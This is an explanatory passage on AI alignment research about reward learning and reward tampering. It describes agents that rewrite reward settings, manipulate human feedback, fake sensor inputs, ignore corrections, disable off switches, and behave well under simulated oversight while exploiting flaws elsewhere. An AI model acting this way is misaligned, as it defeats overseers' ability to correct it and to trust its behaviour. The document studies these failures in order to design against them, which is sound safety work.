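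*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the same difficulty in practice. A model trained on users' clicks can predict how their preferences would change from now on under a new recommender. But the old recommender has already shaped those users, perhaps pushing some of them to extremes. Predicting what they would be like if a different recommender had served them from the start is a separate problem that forward prediction alone doesn't solve.

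Designers can use cruder substitutes. Farquhar and colleagues compare three in a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. The first uses the preferences that would result from a default policy of recommending topics at random. The second assumes that each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more attractive at every step. The third freezes preferences at their starting values. Across 100 runs, all three reduced the change in users' preferences by similar amounts without meaningful harm to accuracy. The default policy did marginally better, and none increased training time by more than 15%. The simulation was a best case for the default policy, because the experimenters knew exactly how users would respond to random recommendations.

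In 2017, Armstrong proposed a method for question-answering systems that makes the default case happen some of the time. A random draw decides whether anyone reads the system's answer, and the system earns reward only when nobody does. If the question is what a share price will be next week, for example, the system can then compare its answer with a price that the answer did not affect. This works when the default is only that nobody reads a message, but it is much harder to arrange a default in which a household robot was never there.

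### Pressing people for answers

When the reward is independent of the agent's actions, the agent still has a reason to find out what that reward is. Everitt and Hutter show that their counterfactual agent has an incentive to make people's feedback more informative, but not to distort it. They consider this effect typically desirable, and in the gridworld it is why the agent goes to its mother.

The same incentive can lead an agent to press people too hard. With all four worlds equally likely, an agent that knew its mother's answer from the start would average a reward of (9.9 + 0.9)/2 = 5.4, while one that never learned it would average 4.9. The agent will therefore give up as much as 0.5 to find out. Neither reward function takes the mother's comfort into account, so the agent would be as willing to wake her at night or read her letters as to ask politely, if each reduced its reward by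 the same amount. An answer she gives only to make the agent go away is of little use to it, because that answer is poor evidence of what she would have said under the default policy. This gives the agent a reason to choose methods that produce reliable answers, but those methods may be no kinder to her.

### When people change their minds because of the agent

A default policy can also make an agent disregard a real instruction. Suppose the household robot's default policy is to wait in its owner's room until the owner tells it what to do, and that the owner would have said "cook". The robot predicts this and goes straight to the kitchen, where it sets off the smoke alarm. The owner runs in and tells it to stop cooking and wash the floor. Under the default policy there would have been no smoke, so the owner would not have given this instruction. The robot therefore learns that the owner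 is upset but keeps its reward function for cooking.

Everitt and Hutter's agent responds to feedback if, in its model, the feedback is evidence of what the user would have said under the safe policy. It therefore responds to corrections that reveal what the user wanted all along, but not to a change of mind that its own behaviour caused, even if that behaviour gave the user a good reason to reconsider.

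Armstrong and O'Rourke draw the same limit. They recommend the default policy, which they call the policy counterfactual, where a suitable one exists, but not where people need to control the agent in the actual world. For that purpose they offer a second method, the **causal counterfactual**. Suppose the agent should maximise R₁ if some event X happens, such as a person pressing a button, and R₀ if it doesn't. The designer looks for two stand-in events, Y₁ for X and Y₀ for not-X, and uses the reward

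I(Y₁) × R₁ + I(Y₀) × R₀

where I(Y) is the probability, given the complete history, that Y happened. The stand-ins must meet four conditions:

- The agent's policy does not affect the expected probability of either stand-in.
- After any history, Y₁ is at most as probable as X would be under whichever policy makes X least likely. The same holds for Y₀ and not-X.
- Each stand-in is statistically independent of the reward function it multiplies.
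- The agent can never rule out both.

If X has become certain, whatever the agent does next, then not-X has probability zero, and so does Y₀, by the second condition. The formula then reduces to R₁ multiplied by the probability of Y₁. That probability may be tiny, but it scales the value of every policy equally, so the agent maximises R₁. Before X is settled, the agent gains nothing by making it more or less likely, because the reward depends on the stand-ins, which the agent can't influence.

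For the wristband robot, X is the person having an actual wristband. Y₁ and Y₀ are both events in which a human checks the person's ID, with the person old enough in Y₁ and under age in Y₀. Suppose someone looks old enough, has received a wristband from the robot and still has it at the bar. The probability of Y₁ is 2/299, and the probability of Y₀ is zero, because a human check on someone under age would have removed the wristband. Serving this person therefore gives a reward of 2/299. If the robot has refused a wristband to someone who looks too young, and that person still has none, serving them gives a reward of −2/299, so at the bar the robot decides whom to serve by whether they actually have a wristband.

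At the door, however, the robot can't earn more from drinks by giving out more wristbands. If a person looks too young, the robot's expected reward from later drinks is 1/300 whether it gives them a wristband or refuses, because that is the chance that the person is old enough and a human checks. The expected penalty is 1/300 for refusing and 2/300 for giving a wristband, so the robot refuses.

The method works only if the robot cannot influence who gets checked by a human. If it could, for instance by distracting the staff, it could change the probabilities of Y₁ and Y₀, and the first condition would fail. Other applications would need a similar random process that the agent cannot affect and that sometimes produces each outcome. The method also makes the agent merely indifferent to X, so it has no reason of its own to repair a broken button. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope that later research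 will lead to agents that actively help people correct them.

### Restarting the default at every step

The default can also take account of real events if it restarts from the present situation whenever the agent makes a decision. Researchers who try to limit an agent's side effects have faced the same choice, because they penalise the agent for differences between the actual world and some baseline. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that it did not cause. *Low impact agency* finds that if the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent that has done something drastic should then reverse it as far as possible, even if the reversal does harm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so the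 agent isn't penalised repeatedly for the effects of one action, or penalised at all for staying idle.

A default policy that only fixes the reward function gives an agent no reason to undo its past actions. But Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which it still matters whether the policy starts at the beginning of the episode or at the present step. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1, and the short way would give 10, but somebody is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues score each action as if the person will stay in their current position, so the agent gains nothing by pushing the person and takes the long way.

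Suppose the agent sometimes acts at random and pushes the person in by accident. The restarted default begins from the new situation, so the agent takes the short way for a reward of 10. An agent whose default started at the beginning of the episode would still treat the path as blocked.

With a restarted default, the household robot could obey its owner after the smoke alarm, because the new instruction would be part of the situation the default starts from. It would also accept any instruction its own mistakes had produced. At each decision the robot has no motive to change what it will be told, but it loses protection against influence it has already had. Its standard can also change from one step to the next, which can make it abandon earlier plans.

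*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses a related idea to make an agent accept real updates to its goal. Each action earns the value it would have if the agent rejected updates and kept pursuing its original goal, and actions that accept updates earn a small fixed amount more. The agent receives this reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so a later change of goal can't reduce it. The agent therefore loses nothing by letting people correct it. But because the reward is calculated as if the original goal will last, the agent may start long projects that it would have to stop once its goal changes.

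## Reward tampering: the causal routes from action to reward signal

A good default policy removes an agent's reason to steer what it learns, but learning a reward function is only one step in producing the reward signal. Sensors record what happened, and a program turns their readings into a number. People maintain the program and give the feedback that trains it. All of these are part of the agent's environment, so a capable agent could interfere with any of them.

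Everitt and Hutter analysed these possibilities in 2019 and published a revised version with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna in 2021. An agent normally does well by changing the world to match its objective, for example by guessing the right label for a picture. Tampering means changing the objective instead, for example by altering the scoring so that every label counts as right.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

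Everitt and Hutter draw each case as a causal influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, round nodes are chance events, and diamond-shaped nodes are rewards, whose sum the agent tries to maximise. A solid arrow means one node can affect another. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and its policy can depend only on that information.

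In the diagram of an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, the first state and the first action have arrows to the second state, which has an arrow to the second reward. The intended route to reward is therefore

first action → second state → second reward

An agent can influence only what lies downstream of its decisions, and it gains from influencing something only if a reward lies further downstream. A variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. A cleaning robot's wheels may leave tracks in the garden, but if no directed path leads from the tracks to its reward, it has no reason to make or avoid them.

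Some paths pass through the agent's later decisions. For example, if the household robot's reward depends on a job its owner has already chosen, the owner's answer can affect the reward only by changing what the robot does next. The robot then has a reason to get an informative answer, but no reason to prefer "cook" to "wash". If the answer could also affect the reward without going through the robot's decisions, the robot might have a reason to control the answer too. Everitt and Hutter count only this reason to control the answer as an incentive to tamper.

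A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For example, if the reward program already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing the program, even though a path from its action to its reward runs through it. The diagram also doesn't show how much the agent would gain from a change or how much effort the change would take.

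A designer can use a causal diagram to rule out a goal only if the diagram includes all the arrows. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and Hutter note that an agent could use this bug to set its own score. A designer who didn't know about the bug would have left that path out of the diagram.

### Changing the reward program

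Everitt and Hutter adapt their rocks and diamonds gridworld, in which the user wants diamonds but no rocks in a goal area, to each kind of tampering. In the version for tampering with the reward program, two squares of the grid hold the program's settings, and the reward at each step is

(diamond setting) × (diamonds in goal area) + (rock setting) × (rocks in goal area)

The diamond setting starts at +1 and the rock setting at −1, as the user wants. Each setting flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on its square.

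Suppose that the agent has time to move one diamond and one rock. If it leaves the settings alone, it can do no better than to move only the diamond, for a reward of 1 per step. If it first steps on the rock square, it can move both objects and get 2 per step. By the user's original standard, the rock cancels out the diamond and the result is worth 0. An ordinary reward maximiser will flip the setting whenever the episode is long enough to repay the detour. In the diagram, this adds a second route to reward:

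first action → settings at step two → second reward

The agent can find this route without understanding the program. If it learns to predict its reward from experience, it may cross the rock square by accident a few times, notice that rocks have become valuable, and start planning to cross it.

Everitt and Hutter also imagine a program that maintains a company's computers. It detects that a variable in memory always matches its own reward, raises the variable far beyond its usual range, and encrypts the system so that nobody can lower the value. As a real parallel, they cite a 1954 experiment by James Olds and Peter Milner, in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. The rats became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

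### Tampering with the feedback

If people's feedback trains the reward program, an agent can change the program indirectly, by influencing that feedback. In this version of the gridworld, the agent doesn't know at the start whether the user wants diamonds, rocks, both or neither. It can ask the truthful expert or the fool who approves of everything, and the reward program treats either answer as true.

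Suppose the user is equally likely to value or dislike each kind of object, and one diamond and one rock are again within reach. If the agent asks the expert, it gets an average reward of 1 per step, because each object is worth moving half the time. If it asks the fool, it gets 2 per step by moving both objects, but the user's average benefit is 0. The agent's choice of whom to ask changes the reward function it can expect to learn, so this learning process is riggable.

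The agent may consult the fool even when it already has the right answer. In a numerical example from Everitt and Hutter, the expert has told the agent that the user wants diamonds, and the agent has two actions left. Attempts to collect a diamond succeed one time in four, while attempts to collect a rock always succeed. The fool in this version always says "rock", and the program rewards collecting whatever the latest answer named. Two attempts at diamonds yield an average reward of 0.5, while asking the fool and then collecting a rock yields 1, so an ordinary reward maximiser asks the fool. With ten actions left, the average reward would be 2.5 for attempting diamonds and 9 for asking the fool and then collecting rocks.

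The path now runs from the agent's action to the state, then to the feedback, and then to the reward. Because the feedback alters the reward function that the program applies, feedback tampering is an indirect form of reward-function tampering.

An agent can tamper with feedback without misleading anyone. If a user trains a robot by pressing a button on its head, the robot might learn to press the button by banging its head against a wall. In another hypothetical case from Everitt and Hutter, a program that runs a city learns what residents want through a web form, and starts submitting approvals of its own actions. An agent exploiting a mistake in its reward function may also have an incentive to stop people from giving feedback, since their feedback could correct the mistake.

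### Falsifying the inputs

An agent can also leave the reward function unchanged and falsify the function's input. In the gridworld version of input tampering, the agent and the reward program share a camera that shows only the agent's square and the eight around it. One special square adds a fake diamond to this view, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped in front of the camera.

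The program pays for diamonds that appear to be in the goal area, so a reward maximiser visits the special square until fake diamonds cover its whole view, and then walks to the goal area. It has to memorise the way there first, because the fakes hide the real squares. The path is

first action → pictures on the camera → second observation → second reward

Sharing a camera between the agent and the reward program gives some protection, because the agent loses useful information when it covers the camera. If the reward program has its own camera, the agent can cover that one completely and still see where it is going.

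Everitt and Hutter cite a real case in which an agent was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place its hand so that a human judge thought it was holding the object.

Input tampering can also count as reward gaming, because a reward function that gives reward for anything that looks like a diamond is badly specified. Whether a case counts as gaming or tampering therefore depends partly on whether one places the fault in the function, for relying on its inputs, or in the agent, for falsifying them.

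Ring and Orseau (2011) studied an extreme form of input tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their agents are based on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Each agent has access to a "delusion box", which lets it change its inputs in any way. LessWrong's *delusion box* explains why an ordinary reinforcement learner would use the box. The learner's utility depends only on its inputs, so it would replace them with whatever indicates maximum reward, regardless of what happened in the outside world.

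Ring and Orseau also made the agent's code part of the environment, where other things can alter it. They compared agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge. They found that, under reasonable conditions, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive by keeping its code intact. This makes sense for an agent that can give itself maximum reward, because it can lose that reward only if something alters its code. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved completely as expected. Inputs that an agent writes for itself tell it little about the world, so a knowledge-seeking agent has little reason to write them.

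### Why the designer's intentions have to be stated

The usual description of a reinforcement-learning problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and the reward for each state. The gridworld with switchable settings fits this description if each state includes the settings as well as the positions of the objects. The state "diamond and rock in the goal area, both settings at +1" then has a reward of 2, so under this description an agent that reaches it has solved the problem well.

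In the decision process, the settings and the rocks are both parts of the state. If the same grid were a puzzle in which the player is meant to find and use the switches, the states, probabilities and rewards would be identical. So we can't tell from a decision process alone whether an agent is tampering.

A designer can make the distinction only by adding some information about what they intended. Everitt and Hutter split the state into the settings of the reward function and the rest of the world. They assume that the initial settings express what the user wants, and that the user cares about rocks and diamonds but rarely about the settings themselves. If the initial settings were wrong, an agent that changed them might be helping the user.

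They also assume, for simplicity, that the settings do not directly affect the rest of the world. This assumption can fail when programs can read each other's code. An agent may then need to change its reward function to make a good agreement with another program, and the change would serve its original objective.

It also matters who made the change. Flipping the rock setting is a correction if the user does it because they have decided they want rocks, and an accident if the agent does it by crossing the square on its way somewhere else, for reasons unrelated to the reward. The definition of reward tampering therefore refers to *inappropriate* influence, which a designer can identify only by knowing which changes the user wanted and who caused them.

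### Learning from a signal that may be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what an agent can learn when its reward signal may be false, whatever the cause. Its corrupt-reward decision process has a true reward function and a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the signal reads 1 whatever the true reward is.

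The same model covers reward gaming, sensor faults and tampering. In this model, an agent that hijacks its reward channel has moved to a state where the observed and true rewards differ. The designer doesn't have to specify how the signal went wrong, but must still assume that a true reward exists.

The first result is an impossibility theorem. Suppose the signal is 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and the robot has no other information. The two readings might be correct or reversed. If the robot spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, it earns p per step in the first case and 1 − p in the second. A robot that knew which case it was in would earn 1 per step, so this robot loses at least half the possible reward in at least one case.

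The proof extends this to any set of states. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, each world has a counterpart in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the signal stays the same. An agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, whatever its policy, so the worst-case loss of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because a signal that could be corrupt in any way has no connection to the true reward. An agent can learn from the signal only with some assumption about how the signal might be wrong.

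An agent can do badly even if only a few states can be corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and many states have a high true reward. Everitt and colleagues compare an agent that maximises the observed reward with a Bayesian agent that treats it only as evidence about the true reward. Under these assumptions, both agents can lose as much as 1 − 1/n per step when n states might be corrupt, or 0.99 if n is 100.

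This is because each agent eventually visits every state and settles on the one that looks best. Another world could produce exactly the same signals even though that state has the lowest true reward and some other state has the highest. Only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen, and the agent never gets evidence that would reveal them.

This is a worst-case result, so the Bayesian agent may still do well in most of the worlds it considers likely. But the result shows that an agent with no incentive to corrupt its evidence can be misled by evidence that is already corrupt. An uninfluenceable learner faces the same risk if its assumptions about where its evidence comes from are wrong.

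### Richer feedback as a remedy

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other evidence to correct a falsely high reward from a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues propose "decoupled" feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while in other states. For example, a robot that observes a high reward in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is that valuable.

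Suppose there are two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent that observes a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B can rule out only the possibility that A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, since both signals would then be false. If each state instead provides information about both states, and both indicate that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, the agent can be certain of those values, because any others would mean that both states were corrupt.

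More generally, let q be the largest possible number of corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the reports can be false, so the majority is correct. The Bayesian agent's average loss per step then falls to zero over time.

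Some kinds of feedback are more robust than others because they let a robot learn about a situation without being in it. A person can evaluate any situation while the robot is in a laboratory that its designers have secured, and stories can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot watches what a person does, is less robust because the person's actions mostly concern the robot's present surroundings. In one example, a robot in a particular state always misperceives the person as choosing to stay there. The robot gets evidence about that state only while it is in it, so it concludes that the person likes the state and stays there.

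The guarantee covers only errors that depend on where the agent is, such as a faulty sensor in the shower. If an agent has persuaded its supervisor that showering is valuable, the supervisor will give the same wrong answer whether the agent is in the kitchen or the laboratory. Richer feedback is therefore a better defence against false inputs than against feedback tampering. Everitt and colleagues say that errors by people giving feedback probably need different assumptions.

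When richer feedback is not available, they suggest making the agent optimise less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random from the states whose observed reward is above some threshold. This helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximiser prefers. Under the generous assumptions above, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent's average loss is at most about 0.06 per step. Their version for more realistic environments requires too much computation to use in practice.

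### An experiment with a reset action

Researchers have also observed input tampering in small trained agents. Designers sometimes add an intrinsic reward, an extra signal that encourages an agent to explore or complete useful steps before it has learned the whole task. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used a computer search to find such rewards, then tested whether one could withstand an exploit that was absent from the search.

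Each candidate reward gives the agent four "needs", which it relieves by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing something. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and may grow again over time. The agent's "drive" is a weighted sum of the squared needs, and its intrinsic reward at each step is how much the drive falls, so the reward is negative if the drive rises.

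The search compared 240 candidates by how well agents trained with them learned two gridworld tasks. Metoyer then took one of the winners and trained new agents with it on DoorKey-8x8, in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. For half of the runs, Metoyer changed an action that normally does nothing so that it reset all four needs to zero. Pressing it paid out the whole current drive at no cost. There were 20 training runs, or seeds, in each condition:

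| Measure | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate over the whole of training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Seeds that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Share of steps spent on the action, last tenth of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |
| Mean intrinsic reward per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |

Before running the test, Metoyer publicly registered the prediction that performance would collapse. With the reset action, the agents did worse than agents trained on the task reward alone, whose mean success rate was 0.286, although that comparison used different seeds and Metoyer had not registered a test for it. Metoyer classes the reset as input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input, not the function itself.

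It is less clear that the agents were pursuing the reset. Metoyer labelled their behaviour "wireheading-like", partly because they took the action more than once per episode, but calls this criterion weak. An agent that fails the task has long episodes, so it would probably take the action more than once by chance. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would take it on 14.3% of steps. Late in training, these agents took it at just over half that rate, although earlier they had taken it more often than chance. Metoyer therefore treats the fall in success as the main evidence.

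The agents with the reset action also gave up far more reward than they gained. They collected only 0.045 more intrinsic reward per episode than the others, and most of them failed to learn the task, which gives a reward of more than 0.9 when solved quickly. An agent could have collected both rewards. The intrinsic reward in an episode cannot exceed the starting drive of 0.64, and an agent could have collected all of it with one press before solving the task.

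*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) examined this mismatch earlier, using a similar reward designed by hand. With a reset action, 2 of 80 seeds solved DoorKey-8x8, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet on each of 200 sampled layouts, the best possible policy under this reward solved the task. In a smaller grid, the best policy used the reset action once or twice, still reached the goal, and gained only 0.012 to 0.048 from the resets. The trained agents' choices instead stayed close to random.

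The reset action therefore gave the agents a small incentive to tamper, but their failure to learn caused most of the damage. From the incentives alone, one could have identified the route from the action to the reward, but would have expected much milder behaviour from an agent that optimised well. In the hand-designed version, the agent solved the task in every seed with a penalty of 0.1 for each press, but in only 3 of 20 seeds with a penalty of 0.01.

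The test covered one searched reward, one task and one learning algorithm, and the agent never had to give anything up to press. Metoyer attributes the reward's vulnerability to the search, which could not select against the exploit because its environments did not contain it. Metoyer recommends that designers include any exploits they can anticipate in the environments where they select a reward.

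## Agent designs that remove the motive to tamper

Designers can block or penalise the exploits they think of, but a capable agent may find others. Everitt and Hutter don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable. They look instead for objectives under which the agent would gain nothing by tampering. Most of their designs take a part of the reward process that the agent could change and replace it with either that part's present value or a hidden fact about the world, neither of which the agent can change.

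### Judging future states by the present reward function

An ordinary reward maximiser plans for whatever reward function will be in force when each reward arrives. If sₜ is the state at step t and θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function at that step, the agent maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ) over the steps to come. Under **current-reward optimisation**, an agent at step k instead maximises

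R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + … + R(sₘ; θₖ)

where m is the last step. It predicts the states a plan would lead to and scores all of them with the settings it has now. In the causal influence diagram, the direct path from the later settings to the reward is gone. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function.

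The agent plans again at the next step with the settings it has then, so changing the settings still changes its behaviour. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out to make room for diamonds. Whether it resists the correction depends on whether it foresees that the correction will change its behaviour.

In one version of the rocks and diamonds gridworld, the reward program starts out wrong. It gives 1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond, although the user wants diamonds. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects both settings, and the agent can also flip a setting itself by stepping on that setting's square. Suppose it has time to move one rock and one diamond. Its main plans then have these values per step:

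| Plan | By the settings in force at the time | By the present settings |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user, collect the rock | 1 | 1 |
| Set both settings to +1, collect both objects | 2 | 0 |
| Meet the user, collect the diamond | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary maximiser goes by the middle column, so it tampers and collects both objects. An agent that uses its present settings and foresees its own later behaviour goes by the last column. It leaves the settings alone, but it also walks around the user and collects the rock. The remaining path to reward runs through its own later choices:

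present action → later settings → later action → later state → reward by the present settings

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would protect their goals for this reason.

In the other version of the design, the agent plans as if it would go on collecting rocks whatever happened to its settings. Neither meeting the user nor flipping a setting then changes the value of any plan, so the agent has no reason to seek or avoid either. In this grid, the user stands on the shortest path to the rocks. The agent walks past, the user corrects its settings, and from then on it collects diamonds as intended. Because the agent does not seek correction, a user standing off its route would never have corrected it. It could also cross a settings square by accident, since it has no reason to avoid one. Everitt and Hutter therefore say the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters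 more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

These results depend on the reward function being **private**, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails for programs that read each other's code and make agreements based on it.

The reward function must also be **state-based**, meaning that it scores things in the world and never its own later settings. If it gave a bonus for having a particular setting tomorrow, the agent would have a motive to bring that setting about.

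For the agent that foresees changes to its reward function, that function must also be **uninformative**, meaning that its settings reveal nothing about how the world will develop. If the user's corrections showed where the diamonds are, for example, the agent might provoke a correction to find them. The agent that ignores changes doesn't need this assumption if it also plans as though it will never see the reward function's later settings.

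Everitt and Hutter expect many real situations to break these assumptions to some degree, and they recommend judging case by case how much harm that does.

### Which standard algorithms ignore interference

A designer may get either version without choosing it, because common learning algorithms differ in what they take into account. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose actions may be overridden before they take effect, such as when a supervisor stops a robot or damage keeps it from moving as planned.

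Three of their four algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and γ is a discount on later reward. The algorithms use different actions for a′:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, even if a supervisor would never let the agent carry it out.
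- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, before any override.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually carried out.

The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, makes no such estimates. It tries out whole policies and moves towards those that collect the most reward.

Langlois and Everitt prove that, with enough exploration, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent's actions. If Empirical Sarsa converges, its policy accounts for overrides of later actions but not of the current one. The evolution strategy accounts for everything that affects its reward.

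They checked this in three small environments. In one, a supervisor may halt the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In another, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random. The last tests oversight by simulation. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice one time in ten. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3.

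| Algorithm | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky | Choice under simulated oversight | Average reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Reality; tries to exploit everywhere | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Simulation; tries to exploit everywhere | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Reality; exploits only there | 2.7 |

An agent that always did the task properly would average 1.8 in the last environment. The evolution strategy scores higher by behaving well in the test and exploiting the flaw where that yields more reward. All 100 training runs of each algorithm in this environment ended in the behaviour shown. The off-switch and whisky results come from 15 runs each and are less uniform, since individual Virtual Sarsa runs alternated between disabling the off switch and leaving it alone. Langlois and Everitt argue that the lowest-scoring agents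 are preferable because they exploit the flaw openly, which shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

An agent that ignores its supervisor's interference also ignores damage to itself, as happens with the whisky. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by treating the whisky as part of the environment, so that the algorithm learns from the action it intended and the result. The experiments also tested only changes to actions, not changes to reward functions. Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to its reward function and that some forms of Sarsa may take them into account.

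### Treating the intended reward as a hidden fact

Under current-reward optimisation, an agent keeps a possibly wrong reward function until somebody changes it. An agent can instead treat the reward function its user intends as an unknown fact, θ*, and maximise R(sₜ; θ*) averaged over its beliefs about θ*. Its objective then no longer includes the program that computes rewards, and it treats what people say and do only as evidence about θ*. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works this way. It is a game in which a person and an agent try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what that function is.

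In the diagram for this design, every path from people's feedback to the reward passes through the agent's later actions. The agent therefore has a reason to make the feedback more informative but no reason to push it in a particular direction. This again requires that the feedback not affect the world or the reward in any other way. The intended reward function must also reveal nothing about how the world works, since otherwise the agent might seek feedback for that information. In the gridworld with the wrong initial settings, an agent that knows it can trust the user goes to the user at once, learns that the user wants diamonds, and collects them. It would not learn from a source it knew to be unreliable.

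The agent cannot learn whom to trust from its own data alone. It needs a likelihood, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback under each possible θ*. An agent can check most of its predictions against experience, but it never observes θ* or the rewards that θ* would give, so it cannot check the likelihood and the designer has to supply it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the likelihood from the assumption that people pursue their goals fairly rationally. A common version, the Boltzmann model, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × the value of that action to the person). People then usually choose the better action, and β sets how reliably they choose it. Everitt and Hutter object that this model does not cover feedback the agent has tampered with. A person the agent has deceived may act in ways that don't fit a rational pursuit of the task,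 and the agent would still treat those actions as genuine evidence.

A wrong likelihood can also make the agent disregard a real correction, even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose the household robot considers cooking and washing equally likely, starts on the pizzas, and hears its owner say "wash". If it assumes that owners name the right job 95% of the time, the probability of washing rises to 0.95. If it assumes that an owner who smells smoke will order it out of the kitchen whatever job needs doing, the probability stays at one half. And if the designer left washing off the list of candidates, no instruction can raise its probability above zero under Bayes' rule.

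With direct learning, an agent may ignore corrections, which Everitt and Hutter, citing Ryan Carey and others, accept as a drawback. Ignoring a correction does no harm if the correction was a mistake, but an agent with the wrong model can't tell. The default-policy design doesn't need a hand-written likelihood, because the agent can learn from experience how people's feedback comes about, but this agent has its own reasons to ignore some corrections. Both designs can require a lot of computation. In return, an agent that is unsure what it will be asked to do can prepare for several possibilities, which may make it more careful about side effects.

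### Rewards that look past the latest observation

An agent with the right reward function may still cover the camera that the function relies on. One remedy is to compute the reward from the whole history of actions and observations. That history includes the agent's visit to the square that adds fake diamonds to its view, so the reward function can discount the diamonds that appear afterwards.

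Everitt and Hutter show that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function gives reward as long as every action matches that policy, and stops giving it at the first deviation. In their gridworld with fake diamonds, it would reward only an agent that takes one step up, moves to the right and then stops. But a designer who could write this function could program those moves directly. A useful function would recognise a finished task however the agent completed it, and the existence argument doesn't show how to construct one.

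A history-based reward doesn't cut any causal path. The agent can still falsify its observations, and the design relies on the reward function to detect this. It also doesn't protect against reward-function tampering, because a function no longer determines the reward once the agent has replaced it. Designers would have to combine it with one of the designs above.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed computing the reward from the agent's beliefs. An agent that plans with a predictive model of the world keeps a belief state, a summary of what it has learned so far. If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera, a good model still predicts that the diamond will vanish when the tape comes off, so the belief state records an empty square. A reward function that reads the belief state therefore gives no reward for the picture.

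This moves the weak point from the camera to the predictive model. One model might encode "90% likely to be in state 1, 10% in state 2" as (0.9, 0.1), while another encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches encodings but keeps the same reward function, it will pursue the opposite of its earlier goal. The remedy is again for the agent to plan with its current model. An agent that foresees changes to its model may try to preserve it, whereas one that ignores those changes has no reason to influence the model.

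The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The observations must sometimes reveal how the task is going. If the agent's view stayed false forever, a model trained to predict that view would not need to track the real diamonds. In the gridworld, the agent can clear the fake diamonds from its camera, so predicting what it will see depends on where the real ones are.

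### Decoupled approval in REALab

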